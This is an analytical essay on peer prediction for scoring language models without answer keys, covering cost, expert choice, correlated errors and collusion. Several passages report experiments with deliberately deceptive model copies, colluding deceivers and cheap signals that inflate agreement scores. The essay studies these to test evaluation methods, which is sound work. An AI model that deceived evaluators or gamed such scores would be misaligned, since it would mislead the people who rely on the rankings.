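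An evaluator can spread such costs over many evaluations. AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard from 2023, scores a model by how often an LLM judge prefers its outputs to those of a fixed reference model. Its developers validated the judge on 20,000 human annotations. At two minutes each, these would take about 670 hours, but they can be reused to test every later judge. AlpacaEval's software reports each candidate judge's quality, price and speed, so users can weigh quality against the other two. Four people annotated each of 650 examples. Using four raters for every example would quadruple the cost of human grading, and whether an evaluator needs to do so depends on how much raters agree.

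### How the work grows with more models

The published run has only two participants and one expert. With n participants and m experts, Algorithm 1 goes through n²m combinations of source, target and expert for each question. Each one needs a scoring pass, meaning one calculation of an answer's probability by the expert. The probability without the source's answer is the same for every source, so the program can calculate it once per target and expert, which adds nm passes:

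passes per question = n²m + nm

Marking n answers one at a time takes nm calls, where m is now the number of LLM judges. Having each judge compare every pair of answers takes m × n(n − 1)/2 calls.

| Participants (n) | Experts or judges (m) | Peer prediction passes | Judge calls, single answers | Judge calls, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 330 | 30 | 135 |
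| 20 | 3 | 1,260 | 60 | 570 |

Leaving out the rounds in which a participant is its own target reduces the number of passes to n²m, or 300 for ten participants and three experts. LLM judges often favour an answer because of its position, and showing each pair in both orders to cancel this out doubles the number of calls from 135 to 270.

If running time grew in proportion to the number of passes, an evaluation with ten participants and three experts would take 55 times as long as the published run, or 1,100 to 4,400 GPU hours. At $2.70 an hour, this is about $300 to $1,200 per model. Peer prediction would then clearly cost more than a small judge, but far less than the lay raters.

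This growth makes the guarantee of Theorem 2 impractical to obtain. In the multiple-choice example in the previous section, the theorem required about 1,500 participants and as many experts. Each question would then need 3.4 billion passes, which would take one GPU more than a century at one second per pass.

Evaluators who don't need the guarantee can slow the growth. AlpacaEval does this for judges by comparing every model with the same reference model, so the number of calls is proportional to the number of models. A peer prediction program could use a few random targets for each source instead of all of them, though the scores would be noisier. Adding an eleventh model to a finished evaluation also takes fairly little extra computation. With three experts, scoring the new model against the ten existing ones takes 30 passes per question, because the program already has the probabilities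 of their answers without a source.

### Why reading is cheaper than writing

A scoring pass only processes existing text, while a judge call also writes new text, so their figures are not directly comparable. A language model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, but it has to write new tokens one at a time, and for each one the chip must fetch all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. According to Thunder Compute, the memory of an A100 chip delivers up to about 2,000 gigabytes per second. Each token therefore takes at least about 7 milliseconds, and a 500-token explanation takes at least about 3.5 seconds. Servers reduce the cost per text by writing many texts at the same time, so that they fetch the parameters once for all of them.

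A scoring pass costs less than a call to a judge of the same size that writes out its reasoning, because the target's answer already exists and the expert only reads it. But the written reasoning is useful to evaluators, since it cut GPT-4's grading errors by more than half in the test by Zheng and colleagues.

The advantage disappears if the judge outputs almost nothing, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, where it returned only an integer from 1 to 10. The expert also processes more text than the judge. If each question has 100 tokens and each answer 500, the expert's prompt, including the three earlier questions, comes to about 4,400 tokens with the source's answers and 2,400 without them. For two participants, that is 13,600 tokens per question, or 6,800 per scored answer. The judge processes about 600 tokens per answer, plus instructions and perhaps some examples that are the same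 every time.

By this count, the expert reads about ten times as much as the judge, yet the published running times per model are similar. Both methods probably spend most of that time on a shared step, such as writing the participants' answers. The paper doesn't give separate times for writing and scoring, so it is hard to tell how much an evaluator would save by using a smaller expert.

Long documents are a bigger problem. If participants write 20-page reports instead of short solutions, a prompt with eight of them contains more than 100,000 tokens, which is often more than a small model can take in. Qiu and colleagues already had to reduce the number of examples in the judge's prompt from six to three for the SmolLM models, which include the 135-million-parameter expert. An evaluator could drop the earlier questions from the expert's prompt, but the expert learns from them how the two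 participants usually answer.

The expert must also provide token probabilities, whereas a judge only has to produce text, so any model can be a judge. The program needs the probability that the expert assigns to another model's answer, so a commercial service can't be used as an expert if it returns only text, or gives probabilities only for words its own model has chosen. In practice, this means running a model with publicly available parameters on one's own or rented chips, as Qiu and colleagues did with SmolLM, Mistral and Qwen models. The participants only have to supply text, so companies can have their models evaluated without revealing their parameters.

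### How long an evaluation takes

Dividing the questions among many chips shortens the wait without changing the total GPU hours. If the work divided perfectly, the published peer prediction run would take 10 to 40 hours on two A100s, the minimum hardware that Qiu and colleagues give for replicating their key experiments. On all 32 A100s in their cluster, it would take between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

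This assumes the chips are available. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks GPU prices, reports that GPUs for rent without a long contract were sold out in early 2026. The price of a one-year contract for the H100, the A100's successor, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That increase would barely affect the bill for a run this size, but waiting for a free GPU could take longer than the run.

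LLM judges on commercial services are also fast. In the EPAM case, evaluating the 1,802 files took 14 minutes and 38 seconds with the judge and about 7 seconds without it. At the pace with the judge, 37,000 answers would take about five hours. A traditional formula can be slower than a judge. Grynets and colleagues also tried translation edit rate, which measures how many edits it takes to turn a translation into the reference text. Its running time grows with the square of a file's length, and it hadn't finished after 57 minutes.

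The number of human raters needed depends on the deadline and on whether the grading requires specialists. If a developer releases a new model every three months and raters work 40 hours a week, three lay raters can grade all 37,000 answers before the next release, but the same job takes 36 specialists. Testers who see a model before its release have less time. If they have one week, they need 31 lay raters or 463 specialists. A company could easily find the lay raters, but in many fields it would struggle to find several hundred specialists who are all free in the same week, and it would have to train them to apply the same standard.

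Grading only a sample of 1,000 answers within the week takes one lay rater or 13 specialists. If peer prediction or an LLM judge needs a human check of 500 difficult answers, seven specialists can do it in the same time. The automatic scoring takes no more than a day or two, so the timetable for a pre-release evaluation then depends on how soon those seven people can start.

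## Does peer prediction pick out the honest and correct answers?

A peer prediction score is only useful if it favours good answers, and the theorems don't show that it does for ordinary models. In their experiments, Qiu and colleagues used the score to retrain a deceptive model, to rank models of different sizes and to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. They also tested whether it favours correct answers, but those results are weaker.

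### Retraining a deceptive model

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore the accuracy without an answer key. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered questions, one of which was told to give false but very convincing answers. SmolLM-135M, with 135 million parameters, was the expert. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a question and used 120,000 such pairs for direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer of a pair and less likely to write the other.

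The training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also built pairs from the scores of two LLM judges, SmolLM-135M itself and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Both did worse than peer prediction, although Mistral is about 50 times as large as the expert.

This is a striking result for so small an expert, but the training only restored Llama's ability to give answers it could already give before it was taught to deceive. The same training hardly changed a Llama model without the deceptive fine-tuning. Three of the four copies that supplied the answers were also honest, so a simple rule of preferring the answer most like the others might have produced similar pairs.

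Qiu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the score withstands optimisation pressure, but their test was mild. The model learned from a fixed set of pairs, so it could not try new answers and discover which ones fool the expert.

### Ranking models of different sizes

The ranking experiment used Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as participants and Mistral-7B-v0.3 as the only expert, with the same 37,079 questions from 85 domains. Scores tended to rise with model size. Qiu and colleagues use size as a proxy for quality because the score covers the reasoning as well as the final answer, and they assume that a larger model in the same family reasons better.

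The 405B model appears only in this experiment, so the validation on models with up to 405 billion parameters described in the paper's abstract refers to ranking models that were all trying to answer well. The three models also differ widely in size, each being about six to nine times as large as the next one down. A developer usually needs to make a much finer distinction, such as whether a new version is slightly better than the last.

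Qiu and colleagues also compared the scores with accuracy according to the answer keys. They averaged both within each domain and calculated the correlation, which is 1 for a perfect positive relationship, 0 for none and −1 for a perfect negative one. Overall it was 0.50, but it varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
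| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technology domains | 0.66 |
| All other domains | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The paper gives 123 domains for science and technology and 132 for the rest. These add up to 255, or three times 85, so each data point is probably one of the three models in one domain. If so, the correlations mix differences between models, which an evaluator cares about, with differences between domains. A second comparison avoids this problem by looking at pairs of models, and for every pair, a larger lead in score on a domain went with a larger lead in accuracy. The figures for single subjects are based on fewer data points than the totals, so the −0.56 may be partly due to chance.

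Peer prediction works best in mathematics and physics, where questions often have a definite answer that a program can check against a key. Evaluators have more need of a method without a key in subjects like the humanities, but there the scores had almost no relationship with accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that in scientific subjects models agree more about how others will answer, which would bring those subjects closer to the shared prior of Theorem 1. They leave this hypothesis to future research.

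### Telling honest answers from deceptive ones

In the main deception experiments, all participants were copies of one model and differed only in whether they were instructed to answer honestly or deceptively. A filter removed any passage in which a deceptive copy admitted that its answer was false, since such admissions would have made the task too easy. Qiu and colleagues ran one series each with Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-27B (B stands for billions of parameters). The six experts ranged in size from SmolLM-135M to Qwen2.5-7B.

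They measured resistance to deception with a logistic regression, which converts an answer's score S into a probability that the answer is honest:

P(honest) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bS))

A program fits a and b to the data. The cross-entropy loss then measures how well the scores separate honest from deceptive answers. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the regression gave to the true label, so a lower loss is better. If half of the answers are honest and the scores are useless, p is always 0.5 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If the regression gives the true label a probability of 80% every time, the loss is about 0.223.

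If a score reliably favours deceptive answers, a regression can still achieve a low loss by making b negative. Qiu and colleagues write that they measure how well scores positively predict honesty, which should rule this out, but they don't explain how.

Surprisingly, resistance to deception increased with the capability gap, so weaker experts did better. Qiu and colleagues call this inverse scaling. LLM judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked at a size ratio of more than 100. The claim about ratios above 100 rests on a single pairing, because among the models named only Gemma2-27B and SmolLM-135M are that far apart, with a ratio of 200.

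Qiu and colleagues explain the finding by comparing the setup to a trial. The expert is a juror, the source is an informant, and the target is a defendant whose answer the juror has to predict. If all three are about equally capable, the juror can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A juror who is much weaker than the defendant has to rely on the testimony. Honest testimony then greatly improves the prediction and false testimony greatly worsens it, which makes deception easier to detect.

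This is plausible, but it depends on two conditions. First, the juror must understand the testimony well enough to use it, so below some level of ability a weaker expert will do worse. Second, the false testimony must differ from the defendant's answer to do damage, because if the informant and the defendant tell the same lie, the lie helps the juror. The explanation therefore best fits a pool of mostly honest participants, and what happens when most are deceptive is a separate problem.

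Qiu and colleagues tested whether the method merely rewards answers for resembling the majority. They used six participants, one honest and one deceptive from each of three model families, so honest answers no longer had a majority and the participants were less alike. Weaker experts still did better. The same trend appeared with MisleadLM, a model that became misleading through ordinary training on human feedback rather than through a prompt. These tests make it less likely that the result depends on an honest majority or on prompted lies.

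The scores also predicted honesty better with more participants, and groups of experts tended to beat their own best member by a margin that grew with the size of the group. The best weighting was inversely proportional to model size, so a model half as large counted twice as much. Other weightings did worse, and with some of them, adding experts could reduce performance.

### Are weaker experts really better?

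A further experiment by Qiu and colleagues makes the deception results easier to interpret. The participants were an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, and the researchers counted how often the honest copy scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. They tested six experts on six participant models. The averages in this table are unweighted means of each expert's results.

| Expert | Lowest result | Highest result | Average over six participant models |
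|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 67% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 81% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44% | 70% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 80% | 73% |
| SmolLM-360M | 54% | 80% | 70% |

These averages show no inverse scaling. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two largest experts, has the highest average. Its best result, 81%, came with participants of 1.5 billion parameters, less than a quarter of its size. The expert with the lowest average is in the middle of the size range. The margins of error are at most one percentage point, so these differences are not due to having too few questions.

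The capability gap was largest when the participants had 7 billion parameters. On those two participant models, the three smallest experts averaged between 75% and 78%, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 75%. A small expert can therefore be as good as a large one, which is useful because small experts cost less to run. There is less support for the claim that a weaker expert is better.

The juror explanation doesn't help much here, because with only two participants, an expert with consistent probabilities would produce a tie, as in the coin example. The results therefore depend on inconsistencies in each expert's probabilities, which may be why Qwen2.5-3B did so much worse than the smaller and larger models in its family.

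Results for correct answers vary even more. Here the participants were Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For each question, Qiu and colleagues calculated the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 360M | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5B | 0.195 | −0.024 |
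| 1B | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3B | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7B | −0.160 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction did best with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters. The correlation was half as high with smaller experts, which makes sense if an expert must be able to follow the source's answer. It was negative with the 7-billion-parameter expert, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. That expert was larger than three of the four participants. The juror explanation predicts the least benefit in that case, but it predicts a weak correlation rather than a negative one.

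The 7-billion-parameter model worked better as a judge than for peer prediction. Its value of 0.238 as a judge is the highest in the table, but only slightly above the 0.195 that peer prediction achieved with a model one-fourteenth the size. Peer prediction has a clear advantage only when the available model is small.

### Single questions and averages

All these correlations look low, but Qiu and colleagues argue that they understate how well the method works, because an answer is either right or wrong while its score can take any value. The correlation therefore stays below 1 even if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

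The reply is correct but explains only part of the shortfall. If the scores follow a bell curve and separate right from wrong answers perfectly, the correlation is about 0.80 when half the answers are right and just under 0.6 when one in ten is. A value of 0.195 is far below both. The LLM judge was tested against the same right-or-wrong labels, so the comparison between the two methods is still valid. The labels also can't turn a positive relationship into a negative one.

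A better defence is that single scores are noisy even when the expert's probabilities are accurate. In the coin example with two participants, the correlation between the better participant's score and whether that participant was right is only 0.41. A ranking uses averages, which are less noisy.

Qiu and colleagues consider the correlation of 0.50 between domain averages more meaningful. But it comes from the ranking experiment, which had much stronger participants and a different set-up. Its expert, Mistral-7B, was the same size as the expert that gave −0.160 in the question-by-question test. The results may differ partly because two of the three Llama models were at least ten times as large as their expert.

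Averaging over more questions also removes only random errors, so if the honest copy wins less than half the questions, adding questions makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. If the honest copy wins 60% of questions and the questions are independent, it wins a majority of 100 questions about 97% of the time. If it wins 44%, as it did when Qwen2.5-3B judged copies of Qwen2.5-7B, it wins a majority of 100 questions about 11% of the time and almost never wins a majority of 1,000.

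### Choosing an expert

An evaluator can't tell from an expert's size whether it will perform like Qwen2.5-0.5B or like Qwen2.5-3B, so the trial on tasks with known answers is necessary. A small set is enough for a first selection. With 100 labelled questions, the standard error of a win rate is about five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish an expert that picks the honest copy 80% of the time from one that picks it 50%.

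The harder problem is whether an expert chosen on some models and questions will work on others. Qwen2.5-3B picked the honest copy of Mistral-7B on 70% of questions but the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B on only 44%. An evaluator who had tested it only on Mistral would have thought it adequate. The subject also matters, so an expert that did well on mathematics might fail on history. It would therefore be safer to repeat the check for every new participant and on questions similar to those in the evaluation.

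For frontier models, the questions with known answers are likely to be easier than the questions for which an evaluator needs peer prediction. An expert that works on the easy questions may not work on the hard ones, and the experiments don't address this problem.

Labels for honesty are easier to get than labels for correctness. An evaluator who doesn't know the correct answers can still instruct one copy of the new model to deceive, then check whether the expert scores an honest copy higher. This test would at least expose an expert that scores deception above honesty. It would not show whether the expert can detect honest mistakes, or kinds of lies that the model wouldn't tell on request.

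### Tests of related methods

No one appears to have independently replicated the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, or published a test of their method on the frontier models of 2026. The largest model they evaluated dates from 2024. But other researchers have tested related methods, and their results are relevant to some of the same claims.

Two of these methods use agreement between models to improve answers. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (NeurIPS 2025), several models judge whether another model's answer is correct. The judges earn rewards based on the mutual information between their verdicts, and the answering model adjusts to the majority verdict. The paper reports significant gains in factual accuracy on several benchmarks. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has several models answer in turn, combines their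 answers and uses the mutual information with the combined answer to decide how strongly each model learns from it. Accuracy improved on several mathematics benchmarks without an answer key. Both results suggest that models' answers contain usable information about the truth, but neither paper tests whether a weak expert can rank stronger models.

The most similar method is GEM, a score that Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues designed for texts such as reviews of research papers (*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, 2024). It uses the same difference between two log-probabilities. The target is another person's review, which needn't be especially good, and GPT-4o first rewrites both texts in a uniform style. On about 180 reviews of student projects, GEM's correlation with an instructor's grades was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o as a judge. Without the rewriting, GEM's correlation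 fell to 0.30. Qiu and colleagues don't rewrite answers before scoring them, so differences in style may distort their scores too.

GEM was better than the LLM judge, GPT-4o, at detecting empty reviews. When a model wrote reviews of conference papers from the abstracts alone, GPT-4o rated them 0.7 standard deviations higher than the real reviews, while GEM rated them 0.2 lower. GEM also worked nearly as well with a small evaluator as with a large one. Its rankings with an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.93. This agrees with the finding that small experts can suffice, but it isn't evidence that they are better than large ones.

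The GEM paper warns that its references must include original human writing. If every reviewer submitted a review written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o might unfairly score highest. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, models wrote all the answers.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) tested what happens when someone manipulates the texts. GPT-4o-mini produced translations, summaries and reviews under about 30 instructions, some calling for faithful work and others for lazy or misleading work. In the paper's own method, TVD-MI, a model judges whether two texts are about the same source. The score is the share of matching pairs that the model recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects, minus 1. This estimates a version of mutual information that limits the effect of any single text, whereas a logarithmic score has no upper limit.

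TVD-MI separated faithful from problematic instructions clearly in all ten sets of tasks. The same model, working as a judge that saw only the two texts, did so in four. Robertson and Koyejo then altered summaries of Reddit posts, for example by changing the case of every fifth letter or inserting meaningless tags. They measured how often a pair of faithful summaries outscored a pair that included a problematic one, where 50% is chance:

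| Method | Before manipulation | After manipulation (four types) |
|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 77% | 71–76% |
| Score from token probabilities | 69% | 55–62% |
| LLM judge that also sees the source text | 66% | 54–67% |

The score from token probabilities is the one most like Qiu and colleagues' score, and after manipulation it was no better than the judge. Evidence for TVD-MI therefore doesn't necessarily support Qiu and colleagues' method. The manipulations were also crude. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they didn't test a model that deliberately maximises its overlap with other answers, for instance by including as much detail from the source as possible, whether useful or not.

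The broadest comparison is *Scoring Rules!* by Xu and colleagues, which shares three authors with the GEM paper. It compares GEM, TVD-MI, a new method and four LLM judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, on seven sets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The new method splits a reference text into statements and uses a model to check whether the answer supports each one. It then repeats this with an unrelated reference and subtracts the result, so that vague answers that would fit any question get no credit.

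On unaltered texts, the LLM judges agreed best with human ratings, but they were also the easiest to manipulate. In 30 tests, the researchers changed texts without adding information, for example by rephrasing them, adding empty sentences or making the claims sound more extreme. The judges' scores rose significantly in 18 to 26 of these tests, GEM's in 7, and those of TVD-MI and the new method in none. Another 37 tests removed or corrupted information, which should lower the score. TVD-MI missed 15 of these, GEM 5 and the new method 3. TVD-MI may therefore resist manipulation partly because it is insensitive to changes in general.

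One comparison in *Scoring Rules!* suggests that what a model is asked can matter more than which model is used. As a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave higher scores after 20 of the 30 manipulations. When the same model only had to decide whether an answer supported a statement, no manipulation raised the score. However, the judge agreed better with human ratings on all four sets that had them, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.57, compared with 0.20 to 0.47 for the new method.

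## Can peer prediction rank a model that is better than all its peers?

A model that surpasses all existing ones has only weaker peers, and its peer prediction score depends on how well its answers help an expert predict the peers' answers. Peer prediction can still rank such a model first. In the ranking experiment of Qiu and colleagues, the largest Llama model tended to score highest although both its peers were much smaller. Whether this works for a frontier model depends on how much the peers know and whether they make the same mistakes as each other.

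### Knowledge that no peer shares

Qiu and colleagues raise the most basic objection in their own slides. Suppose Alice knows something unrelated to anything Bob or Carol knows. It won't help Carol predict Bob's answer, so Alice gains nothing by reporting it. Theorem 1 still holds, because she loses nothing by being honest. But if the knowledge takes effort to work out, she is better off leaving it out. Every score based on mutual information has the same problem, because the mutual information between unrelated reports is zero.

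Suppose a new model is the first to answer the rolling-circle problem correctly, with 4, while every peer answers 3. An expert that predicts the peers will answer 3 assigns that answer a probability near 1 whether or not it sees the new model's answer, so the new model scores about zero. If seeing the 4 lowers that probability, the new model's score is negative.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can still teach the expert to predict a less informed target, as Alice could predict Bob's mistake. That is true if the answer mentions the tempting mistake of dividing the radii, but a solution that simply derives 4 doesn't. A model trained on the score might learn to add such remarks, but this would make it better at describing its peers' mistakes, not at geometry.

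The slides suggest using a large and diverse group of participants, so that Alice can never be sure she alone knows something. Qiu and colleagues add that they aren't satisfied with this answer and consider it a heuristic. It is also weakest when it is most needed, which is when one model is far ahead of all others. Such a model has good evidence that no other participant shares its knowledge.

### How finely a weak peer can measure

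On most questions, the peers know at least something. The data processing inequality then limits how much of the new model's knowledge can show up in its score. A peer's answer is the result of processing the question, with some randomness added, and processing can't create information. The new model's answer therefore can't tell more about the peer's answer than it tells about the task itself:

I(model's answer; peer's answer) ≤ I(model's answer; task)

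*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) gives this as a reason to look for methods that don't need peers. The inequality requires the two models' answers to be independent given the task. If their errors are also independent, it holds with the truth in place of the task.

The coin example shows how much information a weak peer loses. The truth is a fair coin toss, and all errors are independent. An old model is right 95% of the time and a new one 99%. Each model's answers help the expert predict the other's equally well, so ranking the two models requires a third participant, the peer. The table gives the mutual information in nats and the number of questions needed for the difference between the models to reach twice its standard error when both answer the same questions.

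| Compared with | Old model (95%) | New model (99%) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth (answer key) | 0.495 | 0.637 | about 140 |
| A peer that is right 90% of the time | 0.288 | 0.351 | about 220 |
| A peer that is right 60% of the time | 0.016 | 0.019 | about 3,800 |

The new model scores higher in every row, so a weak peer doesn't reverse the ranking, but it makes the difference very small. The old model agrees with the 60% peer on 59% of tosses and the new model on 59.8%. Even a perfect model would agree with that peer on only 60%.

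A dataset of 37,000 questions is large enough for this, but its 85 domains average only about 440 questions each, which is far too few to compare the models by subject. The expert's accuracy is a bigger problem. The models' scores differ by only 0.003 nats per question, so an error in the expert's probabilities that favours the old model by that much would make the two models tie, and adding questions wouldn't correct it.

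This is consistent with the finding that weak experts detect deception well, because the expert and the peer have different roles. In the main deception experiments, the juror (the expert) was weak, but the defendant (the peer) was the same model as the informant and therefore just as capable. In the table above, only the peer's accuracy changes from row to row. An evaluator can save money on the expert but still needs strong peers.

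Detecting a lie is also easier than measuring a small improvement. If the old model reported the opposite of what it saw, its agreement with the 60% peer would fall by 18 percentage points, from 59% to 41%. The improvement from 95% to 99% changes agreement by only 0.8 points.

### When models make the same mistakes

If peers share mistakes, their agreement can overstate their accuracy. This is how two weaker participants with identical errors outscored the most accurate one in the earlier coin example. A perfect model can come last with much less overlap than that. Suppose every question has two possible answers, a new model is always right, and its peers are each right 80% of the time. The new model agrees with each peer on 80% of questions. If two peers share half their errors, they are both wrong on 10% of questions and disagree on 20%, so they also agree on 80%, and everyone gets the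 same score. If the peers share more than half their errors, they all outscore the perfect model. The threshold of one half doesn't depend on how accurate the peers are or how many there are, as long as they are equally accurate and every pair overlaps to the same degree.

Actual models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a company that hosts open models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often than others. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had different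 developers and architectures.

Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore used the other models' answers to estimate how plausible each wrong option was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than these estimates predicted. The excess was about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

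When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went to a wrong one.

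The most relevant figures for frontier models come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At these values, when one model errs, a second model also errs about 60% of the time. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where average accuracy was 71%, the figure is about 72%.

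Both correlations are above one half, so by the coin example's arithmetic, a perfect fourth participant would come last in a pool with these three. The margin of error for the first correlation includes values just below one half, but the second is clearly above it. These were judgments of other models' answers, and a real expert's probabilities may differ from the ideal ones in the example. Still, the three companies' leading models are far from independent of one another.

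### Collusion and cheap signals

Participants could also coordinate deliberately. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion. They also had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions, with one, two or three of them instructed to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored above them. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

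The researchers also compared each copy's score with the score it would have received by switching to deception while the other answers stayed the same. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honesty scored higher overall in all three groups. This is encouraging for training, where a model learns from the effects of its own answers. But an evaluator who ranks finished models sees only the actual scores, which can favour a deceptive majority.

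The deceptive copies in this experiment received the same instruction but had no way to agree on a particular lie. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that participants can coordinate without communicating. They give the example of students who grade each other's essays. Judging an essay's quality takes work, but students can see its length, formatting and spelling mistakes at a glance. Students who grade by these features will agree with each other more often than students who read carefully.

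This temptation can be strong. With the numbers from the coin example, two careful graders who are each right 80% of the time earn 0.066 nats from each other. If half the essays are long and both graders pass only the long ones, which takes almost no work, they always agree and earn 0.693 nats, more than ten times as much.

Gao and colleagues prove that if a scheme uses only the participants' reports, without advance knowledge of the relevant probabilities, there are situations in which careful, honest grading isn't the equilibrium with the highest reward for everyone. Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues avoids this result by assuming that each participant has a single private answer to each question. But a language model can write about many things besides the answer, and the score covers the full text. Two participants might both restate the question in detail or add the same textbook facts.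 The earlier answers in the expert's prompt help it predict a fixed template, but not details that change with every question.

### Bigger pools, human participants and spot checks

Qiu and colleagues suggest a large and diverse pool against collusion too, comparing it to the way blockchains tolerate some dishonest members. Size alone helps little if errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues convert n judges, whose errors have an average correlation ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

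n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. As the number of judges grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation. Even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones at a correlation of 0.21, and to fewer than two at 0.56, the correlation among the three frontier models. This calculation applies to averaging judges' verdicts and doesn't translate directly into peer prediction scores, but it shows why adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping.

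Diversity among peers helps more, but using models from different companies doesn't guarantee it. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07. The evaluator therefore faces a trade-off, because the peers with the most independent errors are also the weak ones that measure improvements poorly.

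Tieman and Markou offer a way to look for diverse models of any strength. They measured how similar two models' writing is by how well a compression program can shorten their answers together. The least similar pairs had about half the excess of shared wrong answers that the most similar pairs had (0.086 compared with 0.167). Differences in meaning between the answers did not predict fewer shared errors. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a group more reliable.

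People are another source of diversity, and the slides propose including them as participants. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that their errors would be more independent than those of models. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. However, people are weak peers on tasks where the new model is superhuman. If specialists are right 60% of the time and need 30 minutes per answer, the 3,800 answers in the coin example would take 1,900 hours and cost $190,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. People also fall for some of the same traps as models, as the person who wrote the rolling-circle question did.

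The most reliable remedy is to check some answers against the truth. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. In the first, a trusted grader such as a teaching assistant marks a random sample of the essays, and peer prediction determines the reward for the rest. In the second, students earn a reward for matching the trusted grade on essays that have one, and a fixed reward on the rest. The second scheme ignores peers, so honest work is a student's best strategy whatever the others do. It also needs fewer trusted grades than the first to rule out dishonest equilibria with higher rewards, at least for every applicable peer prediction scheme they know of.

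Qiu and colleagues recommend using some questions with known answers to choose the expert. In the coin example, 140 such questions are enough to tell the new model from the old one without peer prediction. Peer prediction is then useful mainly for questions that are too hard or too expensive to check, but good peers are also scarce for those questions. Spot checks are similarly limited, because they discourage cheating only if participants can't tell which questions the evaluator will check, and a capable model may notice that those are the easier ones.

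### Scoring a model without peers

Robertson replaces the peer with further runs of the same model. His procedure works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and keep its answer.
2. Ask the same question again until the model repeats that answer, and count the attempts, s.
3. Ask other, randomly chosen questions until the model gives that answer, and count the attempts, d.
4. The score is H(d − 1) − H(s − 1), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

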